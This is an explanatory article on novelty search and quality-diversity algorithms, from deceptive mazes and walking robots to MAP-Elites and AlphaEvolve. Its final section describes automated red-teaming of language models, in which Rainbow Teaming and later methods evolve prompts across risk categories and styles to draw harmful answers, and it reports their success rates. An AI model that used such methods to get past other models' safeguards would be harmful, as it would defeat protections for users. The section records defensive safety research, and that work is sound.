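# Novelty search: rewarding new behavior instead of progress toward a goal

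## How novelty search works, shown on a deceptive maze

Novelty search rewards a candidate for behaving differently from everything the search has already produced, regardless of how close the candidate comes to the goal. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, computer scientists at the University of Central Florida, devised it for problems in which rewarding progress toward the goal leads the search into dead ends. They introduced it at ALife 2008, a conference on artificial life, in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008), which tests it on two simulated mazes. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives a fuller account, repeating the maze results, adding a series of checks on them, and applying the method to a two-legged walking robot. Mazes of this kind remain a standard test, and *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative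 Discovery* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes them among its benchmarks.

### Evolving a robot that can cross a maze

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and scores each one. The higher-scoring candidates become parents. The algorithm copies them with small random changes (mutation), sometimes mixing two parents together, then replaces weaker candidates with the offspring and repeats the cycle. Normally the score comes from a fitness function, also called an objective function, which measures how close a candidate comes to the goal.

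In the maze experiments, each candidate is a small neural network that steers a simulated robot. Lehman and Stanley evolved these networks with NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), a method Stanley and Miikkulainen described in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*. NEAT evolves both the wiring of a network and the strengths of its connections. It starts with very simple networks, which grow as occasional mutations add nodes or connections. It also groups networks into species by structure and limits competition between species, so a network with a new part has some time to adjust before it competes with the rest.

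The robot has six sensors that measure the distance to the nearest obstacle and four more that work as a rough compass toward the goal. Its network turns these readings into two commands, one for turning and one for driving. After 400 time steps the trial ends, and the fitness function looks only at where the robot has stopped:

$$f = b_f - d_g$$

Here $d_g$ is the distance from the robot to the goal, and $b_f$ is a constant (300 in the 2008 paper) that keeps the score positive. This score would work very well in an open room, since every step toward the goal raises it.

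The maze has dead ends that lead toward the goal and stop just short of it. A robot that drives into one ends up close to the goal in a straight line, with a wall in between, and gets a high score. To do better, its descendants would have to avoid the dead end and take a corridor that at first leads away from the goal. A robot that manages only the first part of that corridor ends its trial farther from the goal than its parent did, so it scores worse and leaves few or no offspring.

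Following the objective function here takes the search away from the goal, which is called deception. Lehman and Stanley use the word loosely, for any problem on which a reasonable evolutionary algorithm guided by fitness will not reach the goal in a reasonable time. This definition is a little circular, because a problem counts as deceptive once a fitness-guided search has failed on it. It would therefore be more informative to find a method that does well on a deceptive maze than to show that fitness-guided search does badly.

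The robot partway down the long corridor is a stepping stone, an intermediate result from which the search can reach the goal, whatever its score. Lehman and Stanley illustrate this with the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around two fingers when the wearer pulls them apart. To escape, the wearer must first push the fingers together, which looks like getting more stuck. If attempts were scored by how nearly free the fingers are, this necessary move would lower the score.

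Researchers had ways of dealing with deception well before 2008. Some designed a series of increasingly difficult tasks, which works if the designer already knows the intermediate steps. Others kept the population varied so that it would not all settle in the same dead end. NEAT does this by making similar networks share their fitness. All these methods still use a fitness function to select which networks reproduce, and Lehman and Stanley proposed dropping it from selection altogether.

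### The algorithm

Novelty search replaces NEAT's fitness score with a novelty score and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged. One cycle goes as follows.

1. Let each new robot run, and record its behavior descriptor, the numbers that summarize what it did. In the maze these are the two coordinates of the place where it stopped. The route does not count.
2. Compute its novelty score, the average distance from its descriptor to the $k$ nearest descriptors among the current population and the archive, a stored record of earlier robots:

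$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

   where $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbor of $x$.
3. If the score exceeds a threshold $\rho_{min}$, add the robot to the archive.
4. Choose the robots with the highest novelty scores as parents, and mutate them to produce the next ones.
5. Check whether any robot has stopped within five units of the goal. If one has, end the run.

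The fifth step is the only place where the goal enters the procedure, and it has no effect on which robots reproduce. (The robots themselves can sense the direction of the goal, under novelty and fitness alike. Only selection is blind to it.)

In the 2011 experiments, $k$ was 15, the population held 250 robots, and dist was the squared distance between stopping points. The 2008 paper used unsquared distance. In that paper, the threshold for entering the archive drops by 5 percent if 2,500 trials pass without a new entry and rises by 20 percent if more than four robots enter over the same number of trials. These adjustments keep the archive growing at a fairly steady pace even as novelty gets harder to find.

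This made-up example of how the score works uses $k = 2$, plain distance and a fixed threshold of 3. The goal is at (10,0), and three earlier robots have stopped at (8,0), (8,1) and (7,0), all in a dead end near the goal. Four more robots now run, one after another.

| Robot stops at | Distance to goal | Two nearest earlier stops | Novelty score | Enters archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9,0) | 1.00 | (8,0) at 1.00, (8,1) at 1.41 | 1.21 | no |
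| (2,6) | 10.00 | (8,1) at 7.81, (7,0) at 7.81 | 7.81 | yes |
| (2,7) | 10.63 | (2,6) at 1.00, (8,1) at 8.49 | 4.74 | yes |
| (3,6) | 9.22 | (2,6) at 1.00, (2,7) at 1.41 | 1.21 | no |

Fitness would rank the first robot far above the others because it stopped only one unit from the goal. Under novelty it ties for last, because three robots have already been in that corner. The second robot is ten units from the goal and gets the highest score of the four. The third robot would have scored 8.54 if (2,6) had not been on record, but instead it scores 4.74. By the time the fourth robot arrives, a robot in the new region scores no higher than one in the old dead end. The reward for reaching any one place falls as robots collect there, so the search has to move to other places.

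The archive keeps the search moving toward new behavior. Without it, the population could leave a region and later return to it as if it were new. The archive could grow without limit and slow every comparison, so Lehman and Stanley tested a version capped at 250 entries, with the newest overwriting the oldest. Novelty search still solved their harder maze in all 40 runs.

Novelty search also doesn't need to try every possible network, because it only has to cover behavior space, the set of possible descriptors, which in a walled maze is just the floor. NEAT can keep adding connections, so the number of possible networks is unlimited, but vast numbers of them leave the robot in the same spot. Once one robot has stopped there, others that do the same score low on novelty. Simple behaviors tend to come first because NEAT begins with simple networks. A robot that hits a wall at once is novel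 only until the nearby walls are used up, and after that robots have to steer to stop somewhere new.

### What happened in the mazes

Lehman and Stanley compared three versions of NEAT with identical settings. One selected robots by fitness, one by novelty, and one by a random score. Each version ran 40 times on each maze, with at most 250,000 trials per run. The fitness and novelty scores both used only the robots' final positions, so neither had more information about a robot than the other.

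The medium maze has dead ends near the goal, but the detour around them is modest. Fitness-based search and novelty search both solved it in every run. Novelty search needed 18,274 trials on average, and fitness-based search needed 56,334. The counts varied widely from run to run, but a gap of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance. Random selection, which gives the search no guidance, solved the maze in 21 runs, or about half of them.

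In the hard maze, the robots have to pass through areas of much lower fitness before reaching the goal. Novelty search solved it in 39 of 40 runs, taking 35,109 trials on average when it succeeded. Fitness-based search solved it in 3 runs and random selection in 4, so selecting for closeness to the goal worked about as well as selecting at random. Plots of where the robots stopped show them clustered in the dead ends under fitness-based search and spread fairly evenly over the whole maze under novelty search.

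The winning networks also differed in size. On the medium maze, solutions found by fitness-based search averaged about 67 connections, compared with 25 for novelty search. In the 2008 paper, Lehman and Stanley suggest this may be because compact solutions often lie behind deceptive stretches, where a fitness-driven search will miss them. Run length may explain the difference just as well, since NEAT adds structure as it runs and the fitness runs lasted three times as long.

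The hard-maze result is strong, but it comes from a maze built to be deceptive and enclosed by solid walls, with a descriptor that suits the task very well. The rest of the 2011 maze work and the main follow-up are largely about how much of the success depends on those conditions.

### Taking away the walls

The maze's outer walls matter a great deal. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of them, so that a robot could drive into the empty space outside, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Fitness-based search solved it in 2, and the difference is not statistically significant.

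The scoring rule explains why. Outside the maze, a robot can stop somewhere new just by driving off at a slightly different angle, and it learns nothing about corridors by doing so. Inside a closed maze, the robots soon fill the easy places, and then only those that can get round corners can reach new ones. The walls therefore helped guide the search toward useful skills, which people usually expect an objective to do. Rewarding fitness instead fails here too, but the result shows that novelty search needs a behavior space in which new behavior is hard to produce without learning something useful.

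### Choosing what counts as different

The choice of descriptor matters as much as the maze's layout. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example of a bad descriptor. If the descriptor were the direction the robot faces at the end instead of its position, a robot could produce every possible behavior by spinning on the spot, without exploring any of the maze.

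Lehman and Stanley also tried a less obvious bad choice of behavior descriptor, the fitness score itself. The search then rewarded robots for ending at a distance from the goal that no earlier robot had matched. This solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, better than ordinary fitness but far below the 39 solved with final position as the descriptor. All points on a circle around the goal have the same fitness. If some robot has already stopped in a dead end six units from the goal, then a robot six units away on the other side, halfway down the right corridor, counts as a repeat and earns no novelty reward, even though it could lead to the goal.

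Merging neighboring places does little harm unless the merged areas are large. In another test, the researchers laid a grid over the maze and treated all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. Only the coarsest grids, two by two and four by four, made a clear difference. Even the worst, the four-by-four grid with just 16 possible behaviors, took 117,107 trials on average, about three times as many as using the exact position.

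Lehman and Stanley also tested a much longer descriptor of 400 numbers, which recorded the robot's position 200 times during the trial. Novelty search still solved the hard maze about as quickly as before, although one would expect it to get lost among pointless variations of route in such a large behavior space. They credit NEAT for this result, because erratic, pointless routes generally need complicated networks, which NEAT reaches late.

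Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) offer another explanation in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*. The positions along a robot's route are not independent. In the hard maze, a robot's earlier positions largely determine where it stops, so the extra numbers are mostly redundant with the final position. Although the 400-number space is huge, the robots occupy only a small part of it.

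To test the idea, they compared two descriptors, final position alone and eight positions spread over the trial. In the hard maze, the eight positions were highly correlated with the last one, and the two descriptors did equally well. In the medium maze, the correlation was lower, and final position alone was faster. This is what their account predicts, though it does not rule out that NEAT also helps. The results from a third maze, star-shaped with many narrow corridors, did not fit their account. The correlation was only slightly higher than in the medium maze, yet final position alone was much slower. They suspect that so many robots got stuck in the corridors that final position no longer distinguished promising robots from hopeless ones, but they leave the question open.

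Extra numbers in the descriptor can do real damage when they vary freely and have nothing to do with the task. An experiment without robots shows this most clearly. Each candidate consists of four points on a 100-by-100 grid. All four start in one corner, mutation shifts each by up to three cells in either direction, and the goal is to bring the first point to the opposite corner. The other three points don't affect success. When the descriptor included all four points, 29 of 70 runs failed within two million trials. With three points, 21 failed. With only the first point, the search needed 63,440 trials on average.

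Kistemaker and Whiteson then folded the grid. The first fold runs along the diagonal from start to goal, so that each cell shares a descriptor with its mirror image. Mirror-image cells are equally far from the goal, and their descendants have the same chances of reaching it, so treating them as one does not hurt the search. The number of trials fell to 27,427. The second fold runs along the other diagonal. It leaves exactly as many behaviors as the first, but it pairs cells near the start with cells near the goal, and the goal gets the same descriptor as the corner where the population began. With this fold, only 6 of 70 runs succeeded.

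The two folds shrink the space by the same amount, so the size of the space cannot explain the difference. The difference depends on whether the merged candidates have similar prospects. Kistemaker and Whiteson define these prospects as descendant fitness probability, the chance that a candidate will have descendants of a given fitness after a given number of generations of mutation. A good descriptor gives candidates the same value if and only if their chances are similar. This is a more precise version of Lehman and Stanley's conclusion that merging does harm when it hides stepping stones, a term they never strictly define.

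Nobody can compute these probabilities for a realistic problem, and a designer who could would not need to search. The designer has to guess, and guessing well requires knowing which features of behavior matter for reaching the goal. Kistemaker and Whiteson find it ironic that a method meant to work independently of fitness depends on knowledge so closely tied to it. They also see an advantage over hand-crafting a fitness function, because the designer only needs to know that those features matter, not how they lead to the goal. This is easy in a maze, where position is clearly relevant even to someone who doesn't know the way through. It may be much harder for other tasks. By the time *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) was published, there were several reports of novelty search doing poorly in behavior spaces that were too large or had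 dimensions unrelated to the task.

The choice of descriptor matters even more because novelty search tends toward uniform coverage of behavior space in the long run, according to the later paper *Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective*. An algorithm cannot sample that space directly because it can only alter the candidates.

Even with a good descriptor, selection for novelty doesn't reward a robot for doing the job well. Two robots that stop at the goal have the same descriptor even if one drives there directly and the other scrapes along every wall, so the novelty score doesn't favor the better driver. This matters little in a maze, where only reaching the goal counts. Lehman and Stanley acknowledged the limitation in 2008 and suggested refining the most promising finds with an ordinary fitness-based search.

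## Walking robots: from novelty alone to quality-diversity

A maze suits novelty search unusually well, because a robot's position is an obvious descriptor and the walls limit where it can go. Lehman and Stanley therefore also tried the method on two-legged walking, a well-known hard problem in machine learning. Most attempts to evolve a walking controller build in some help, such as forcing the legs to move symmetrically or in a steady rhythm, but Lehman and Stanley built in none.

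The simulated robot has two legs and no torso. Its feet are spheres, and its knees bend backwards like a bird's. The evolved network controls six joint movements, two at each hip and one at each knee. The network's only two inputs indicate whether each foot is touching the ground. A trial ends after 15 simulated seconds, or earlier if the robot falls.

The fitness function was the squared distance between the robot's start and end points. This measure is deceptive because nearly all early networks make the robot fall over immediately. Swinging the legs rhythmically is a stepping stone to walking, but a network that does this scores badly and leaves no offspring if the robot falls early. Novelty search could reward falling over in a new way as much as walking well. Its descriptor was the position of the robot's center of mass, recorded once a second. If the robot fell, the remaining entries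 repeated the place where it fell.

Each method ran 50 times. Controllers from novelty search traveled 4.04 meters on average, compared with 2.88 for fitness-based search. The best gait from novelty search covered 13.7 meters, and the best from fitness-based search covered 6.8. Only three fitness-based runs produced a gait that passed four meters. Novelty search found a rhythmic gait in 80 percent of its runs, while more than 40 percent of the fitness-based runs settled on a gait of fewer than four steps. Novelty search's results also varied more, with a standard deviation of 2.57 meters compared with 1.04, so a single run could still produce a poor gait.

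The ground here is as open as the maze without its outer walls, where novelty search mostly failed. Novelty search probably did better here because a walker, unlike a wheeled robot, has to keep its balance to reach new ground. Once robots have fallen in every direction near the start, reaching any new place requires some walking. The comparison with fitness-based search is slightly less well controlled than in the maze, because the novelty score used the robot's whole path and the fitness function used only its end. Lehman and Stanley argue that a fitness function could not use the path without favoring a particular style of walking.

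As in the maze, novelty search did not reward improvements to a gait once it had found one. Much of the later work tries to add that reward without bringing back the dead ends that come from rewarding only progress toward a goal.

### Putting quality back in

In 2010 Lehman and Stanley proposed minimal criteria novelty search, in which a candidate that falls short of a set threshold gets no reward, however new its behavior. Candidates that meet the threshold compete on novelty as before. In the maze without outer walls, for example, requiring robots to stay inside would remove the reward for driving off into empty space.

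The threshold must be set carefully, because if it is too high, no early candidate passes and the search has nothing to select on. It also guarantees only a minimum level of performance, since a walker that barely passes gets the same credit as one that passes easily.

Another option is to reward fitness and novelty together, but a single contest for fitness favors whichever type of candidate finds the task easiest. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*, compare this to making bacteria compete with bears. Their solution was to compare each candidate only with similar ones. Novelty search already finds a candidate's $k$ nearest neighbors, so the algorithm can also count how many of them the candidate beats:

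$$c(x) = \text{the number of neighbors } \mu_i \text{ with } f(\mu_i) < f(x)$$

Here $f$ is fitness and $k$ is 15. Suppose a tall, thin creature travels three meters and beats 12 of its 15 neighbors, which are also tall and thin, so its local score is 12. A squat creature that travels 20 meters but beats only five of its squat neighbors scores 5.

The algorithm keeps the local score and the novelty score separate. One creature outranks another only if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. A creature can therefore survive by being unusual, by beating others like it, or by doing fairly well at both.

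In the experiment, Lehman and Stanley evolved the bodies of virtual creatures along with the networks that moved them. Fitness was the distance traveled, and the descriptor was body shape, given by height, mass and number of active joints. They compared four kinds of reward: fitness alone, novelty alone, novelty with global competition for fitness, and novelty with local competition. All four also gave some reward for uncommon genome sizes. They ran each setup 15 times, with 1,000 creatures over 500 generations.

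Novelty alone produced many body shapes, but the creatures could not move effectively, since a creature can have a new height or weight without being able to walk. Novelty with global competition found the fittest single creatures, better even than those found by rewarding fitness alone, but it usually converged on one body plan. Local competition did no better than fitness alone on the best single creature, but it covered the range of body shapes as well as novelty alone did.

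To measure how well each search used the shapes it found, Lehman and Stanley divided the range of shapes into bins. They compared the best creature in each bin with the best that any run had found there, using a logarithmic scale because fitness differed so much between bins. Local competition scored highest on this measure. One typical run ended with a one-legged hopper, a crab-like creature and two kinds of quadruped in the same population. However, local competition reached a lower top fitness than global competition, because a population of fixed size that maintains many body plans has fewer places for the fastest one.

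Methods of this kind are called quality-diversity methods. They seek many different behaviors and the best example of each.

### MAP-Elites

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe a simpler way to do this. MAP-Elites, short for Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites, divides behavior space into cells and keeps the best candidate found in each. The user chooses a performance measure, the descriptor, and the cell width. The algorithm places some random candidates in their cells, then repeats the following loop.

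1. Choose an occupied cell at random, with equal chances for all of them.
2. Copy the candidate in that cell and mutate the copy.
3. Run the copy, and record its performance and its descriptor.
4. Find the cell that matches the descriptor.
5. If the cell is empty, or if the copy performs better than the occupant, put the copy there. Otherwise discard the copy.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the cells group walking robots into half-meter bands of height and one-kilogram bands of mass. The algorithm picks a robot that is 0.9 meters tall, weighs 1.5 kilograms and walks six meters. Its mutated copy is 1.1 meters tall, weighs 1.4 kilograms and walks only 2.5 meters. The copy belongs in the next height band, where it replaces a robot that walks two meters, and the parent stays in its own cell. If the mutation had left the height at 0.9 meters, the copy would have had to walk farther than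 its parent's six meters, and the algorithm would have discarded it.

Novelty scores change as the archive fills. In MAP-Elites, each cell has fixed boundaries, and a new solution must outperform the cell's occupant to replace it, so the standard for each cell can only rise. To evaluate a solution's place in the archive, the algorithm looks up one cell instead of measuring distances to many neighbors. It also has no separate population, because the archive supplies all the parents.

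The grid has its own drawbacks. Two nearly identical robots on opposite sides of a boundary can both stay, while two rather different robots in one wide cell have to compete. Each number added to the descriptor multiplies the number of cells. Some cells may stay empty because no possible robot has that combination of features.

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to detect target patterns on both halves of an eight-pixel image. The map sorted the networks by connection cost and by modularity, which is how far a network divides into separate clusters. Over 20 runs each, with the same number of trials, MAP-Elites filled more of the map than fitness-based evolution, novelty search with local competition, or random sampling. It also found the best single network. Mouret and Clune attribute this to deception in the task.

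These results come from a draft labeled preliminary. Random sampling also filled more cells than novelty search with local competition. The researchers could not explain this, so the settings they used for novelty search with local competition may not have suited the task. Their analysis of the ancestry of four of the best networks is more informative. The lines of descent often passed through distant parts of the map, so a network that was merely the best in its own cell had served as a stepping stone to a good network in another.

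### A robot that recovers from damage

A map of good but different behaviors is most useful when the best behavior stops working. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014; published in *Nature* in 2015) used MAP-Elites to prepare a six-legged robot for unforeseen damage.

The robot has 18 motors, and 36 numbers define its gait. The descriptor has six numbers, one for the share of time each leg touches the ground. Each number can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, which gives 5⁶ or 15,625 cells. Performance is walking speed. MAP-Elites ran 40 million simulated trials, which took about two weeks on one computer, and filled about 13,000 cells with different gaits. Engineers need to run the search only once for each robot design.

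When the real robot slows down, it does not try to diagnose the fault. It tries a gait from the map, measures its speed, and uses the result to correct its predictions for the tested gait and for others with similar leg use. The predicted speed of gait $x$ after $t$ tests is

$$\mu_t(x) = P(x) + \mathbf{k}^{\top}\mathbf{K}^{-1}(\mathbf{m}-\mathbf{s})$$

Here $P(x)$ is the gait's speed in simulation, and $\mathbf{m}-\mathbf{s}$ lists each tested gait's measured speed minus its simulated speed. The vector $\mathbf{k}$ holds the similarity of $x$ to each tested gait, and the matrix $\mathbf{K}$ holds the similarities among the tested gaits, with an allowance for measurement noise. A bad result therefore greatly lowers the predicted speeds of similar gaits but barely changes those of very different gaits.

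The robot chooses its next test by weighing predicted speed against uncertainty. It stops once a tested gait reaches more than 90 percent of the highest speed it still predicts for any gait. Suppose the map predicts 0.30 meters per second for a gait, but the damaged robot reaches only 0.05. The robot then lowers its predictions for similar gaits. A gait that barely uses the broken leg keeps its prediction of 0.24, now the highest, so the robot tries it and measures 0.23. This is above 90 percent of 0.24, so the search ends.

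Cully and colleagues ran 240 tests on the physical robot in six conditions, using eight separately generated maps. Their baseline was a standard hand-designed gait that moves the legs in two groups of three.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | Gait found with the map, median (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
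| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Across the four kinds of unrepaired damage, the median recovery took 66 seconds and eight trials, though some runs needed more than two minutes. With at most one leg missing, the damaged robot walked as fast, or nearly as fast, as it had with the hand-designed gait when intact.

When Cully and colleagues applied the same kind of trial and error directly to the 36 gait numbers, without the map, the robot found no gait that worked. The choice of descriptor mattered less than it does for plain novelty search. Even six descriptors drawn at random from a list of 63 gave broadly similar results. This may be because the speed measure already separates good gaits from bad ones within each cell, so the descriptor only has to keep the gaits varied.

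### From gaits to computer programs

Quality-diversity has since spread to searches in which the candidates are computer programs and a language model makes the mutations. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). The user supplies a starting program and an evaluation function that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve draws a parent program and some earlier ones from its database and puts them in a prompt with their scores. A language model then proposes changes to the parent. The system scores the changed program and stores promising results for later prompts.

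The database combines ideas from MAP-Elites and from island models, which evolve several populations in partial isolation. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of the features that keep the stored programs diverse. OpenEvolve, an open-source system of the same type, follows MAP-Elites closely. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025) explains that each cell of OpenEvolve's grid holds at most one program, and a new program replaces the occupant only if it scores higher.

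Variety may have an extra benefit when a language model mutates the programs. Novikov and colleagues found that optimizing for several scores often improved the one score they cared about. They suggest that programs that do well on different measures tend to have different structures, and that showing the model these programs leads it to propose more varied changes.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the four-by-four case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's method was the first improvement for complex matrices in 56 years. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) has since given a 48-multiplication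 method for any number system that allows division by two. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company now regularly uses AlphaEvolve in designing its AI chips.

AlphaEvolve needs an automatic objective score to decide which programs to keep. Novikov and colleagues name this as a limitation, because it rules out tasks that need experiments by hand. Unlike the 2008 method, in which the goal had no influence on selection, AlphaEvolve pursues an objective and uses diversity to avoid getting stuck.

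### When diversity is worth the evaluations

Testing unusual candidates leaves fewer trials for improving the current best. Novikov and colleagues showed that AlphaEvolve does worse when it keeps returning to the starting program instead of building on earlier finds, but that test removes the whole evolutionary process, so it provides little evidence about diversity in particular. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which presents an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, tests diversity more directly by comparing two versions of MAP-Elites with a plain list that accepts a new program only if it beats the worst one already there. The system needed MAP-Elites to surpass AlphaEvolve's results. The better version, which replaced the regular grid with cells built around a fixed number of spread-out points, also used evaluations more efficiently.

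*Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) reports a similar benefit for controlling simulated behavior. A quality-diversity search adjusts a list of numbers that controls how a pretrained model behaves. It reached a higher maximum fitness than an optimizer that selected only for fitness, apparently because the optimizer settled too early on a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves. The comparison used a single optimizer, so it does not show whether several restarts from different points would have done as well.

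Diversity can also waste evaluations, for instance when separate searches keep finding the same things. Liu and colleagues studied this by running novelty search on several related tasks at once. Their method pushes the searches for different tasks toward different kinds of candidates. It also passes candidates between tasks, and does so more often where earlier transfers have proved useful. This generally found more new behaviors than searching each task separately. They then added the objective back in, ranking candidates by a weighted sum of fitness and novelty:

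$$F(x) = w\,f(x) + (1-w)\,\rho(x)$$

With $w = 1$ this is ordinary fitness-based search, and with $w = 0$ it is pure novelty search. The combined method brought additional benefits on problems with deceptive objectives, where one would expect exploration to be worthwhile.

An archive can keep growing after the search has stopped reaching new regions. In *QD-Rec* (2026), which applies a similar search to recommendations, a language model decides whether each new entry differs enough from its nearest neighbors. The average distance between entries changed little after about the first 100 evaluations, although the archive kept growing. The later entries were probably distinct from their neighbors but within the region the archive already covered. Some of the later evaluations were still useful, because the quality of the entries kept changing after their spread leveled off.

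## Searching for varied failures in language models

Red-teaming an AI system means looking for inputs that make it misbehave, so that its developers can fix the faults. Developers can automate much of this work for language models by having one model write test prompts and another score how harmful the tested model's answers are. Searching only for the highest-scoring prompts tends to find one kind of prompt that works and then produce variants of it, so developers learn little about the model's other faults. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual trade-off. Simply asking a model for test prompts gives varied prompts that rarely succeed, while training it to maximize the harmfulness of the answers gives many successful prompts that are much alike.

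In the mazes, variety helped the search reach a single goal. Red-teamers instead want the search to produce a varied set of failures, because developers can't fix the kinds it misses. The damaged robot similarly needed a whole map of gaits.

### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied MAP-Elites to this problem. Its archive is a grid of ten risk categories, such as fraud and self-harm, by ten prompt styles, such as slang and role play. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. After generating some initial prompts, the search repeats the following loop.

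1. Pick a prompt at random from the archive, and choose a cell for its offspring, favoring cells whose current prompts are weak.
2. Have a language model, the mutator, rewrite the prompt once to fit the new risk category and once to fit the new style.
3. Discard the result if its wording is too close to the parent's.
4. Give the new prompt to the target model and collect the answer.
5. Have a judge model compare this answer with the one that the cell's current prompt produced. The prompt with the more harmful answer keeps the cell.

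Rainbow Teaming takes its grid and the contest within each cell from MAP-Elites. But it picks a cell first and instructs the mutator to write a prompt that fits, whereas MAP-Elites measures each offspring to find its cell. This removes a classification step and directs effort to weak cells, but the loop doesn't check that a prompt has the style on its cell's label.

Samvelyan and colleagues ran 2,000 iterations against each of four open models from 2023 and 2024. With GPT-4 as the evaluator, about 92 percent of the prompts in the final archives drew unsafe answers from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98 percent did so from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The larger versions of Llama 2 did no better than the small one, with rates of 90 percent or more. Each archived prompt is the best of many attempts at its cell, so 92 percent means that the search found a failure in about 92 of 100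 cells, not that the model fails 92 percent of the time.

The researchers expected stepping stones to matter, because a prompt that works in one risk category may need only small changes to work in another. They compared the full method with two reduced versions, one that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that varied prompts only within their own cells. Both had lower success rates. In a separate experiment, they searched for trivia questions that a model would get wrong. The full method filled 97 percent of the cells with an average score of 0.91, while writing each question from scratch filled 90 percent with an average score of 0.79.

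The prompts can also serve as training data. Fifteen runs against Llama 2-chat 7B produced 1,500 prompts. Samvelyan and colleagues took the prompts from 12 runs, had a larger model write safe refusals to them, and fine-tuned the target on the result. On the prompts from the other three runs, the success rate fell from 92 percent to 0.3 percent. Those prompts came from the same search against the same model, so they probably resembled the training set closely. Running the whole search again on the fine-tuned model is a harder test. The new search still found failures in 39 percent of the cells, though that is a large improvement on 92 percent. Scores on standard math and knowledge tests fell by less than one percentage point.

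Meta has used Rainbow Teaming on its own models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company's technical report, lists it among the techniques that generated adversarial examples for safety training. Most of the safety data came from people, and Meta gives no separate figure for Rainbow Teaming's contribution. Meta also included harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, to keep the models from refusing too often. Samvelyan and colleagues had trained only on prompts the model should refuse, and they attribute a small drop in helpfulness to this.

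### Later designs

Rainbow Teaming's grid limits each final archive to 100 prompts. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) keeps several prompts in each cell, as Samvelyan and colleagues had suggested. The paper reports 10,418 distinct prompts and a 95.55 percent success rate on the model Ministral-8B, compared with 100 prompts and 54.36 percent for Rainbow Teaming.

Wang and colleagues train models to write the prompts instead of searching for individual prompts. They use four small attacker models, each responsible for some of 11 styles across 14 risk categories, which makes 154 cells. Every 400 training steps, the system reassigns the styles, giving each attacker those it already produces most often. An attacker receives a requested category $c$ and style $s$, writes a prompt $x$, and earns the reward

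$$r(c,s,x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\,p(c \mid x,y)\; p(s \mid x)\; h(x,y)\,\right]$$

Here $y$ is the target's answer and $h$ is its harmfulness score. Judge models estimate the other two terms, which are the probabilities that the exchange falls in the requested category and that the prompt has the requested style. If an answer scores 0.9 for harm and 0.8 for category, but the prompt scores only 0.1 for style, the reward is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.072. Repeating one successful style therefore gets a low reward when a different style is requested.

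The main measure is the QD-score, the sum of the harmfulness scores of the best prompt in each cell, with a maximum of 154. Coverage is the share of cells that contain a prompt. The closest competing method, GFlowNets, also trains an attacker, but it aims for variety in the wording of prompts.

| Target model | Rainbow Teaming: QD-score, coverage | GFlowNets: QD-score, coverage | Wang and colleagues: QD-score, coverage |
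|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.1, 40% | 80.2, 74% | 102.2, 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.2, 66% | 77.0, 75% | 93.9, 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.0, 46% | 101.3, 80% | 130.2, 98% |

The comparison with GFlowNets is fairer than the one with Rainbow Teaming, which started from a weaker set of prompts, because both methods began from the same fine-tuned attacker. The number of attackers seems to matter less than the reward for hitting the requested cell. On Gemma-2-9B, two attackers scored 91.3 and eight scored 99.6.

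*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) searches over named strategies instead of free text. Each candidate is a combination of labeled parts, which a template turns into a prompt. The archive sorts candidates by strategy, text encoding and length, with six categories for each. Each entry is labeled with the kind of weakness it exposes, which makes the results easy for a safety team to read. The search filled 36 of the 216 cells. The highest score against Devstral-small-2, a coding model without dedicated safety training, was 1.0. It was 0.8 against GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 0.4 against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where 0.4 means an ambiguous answer.

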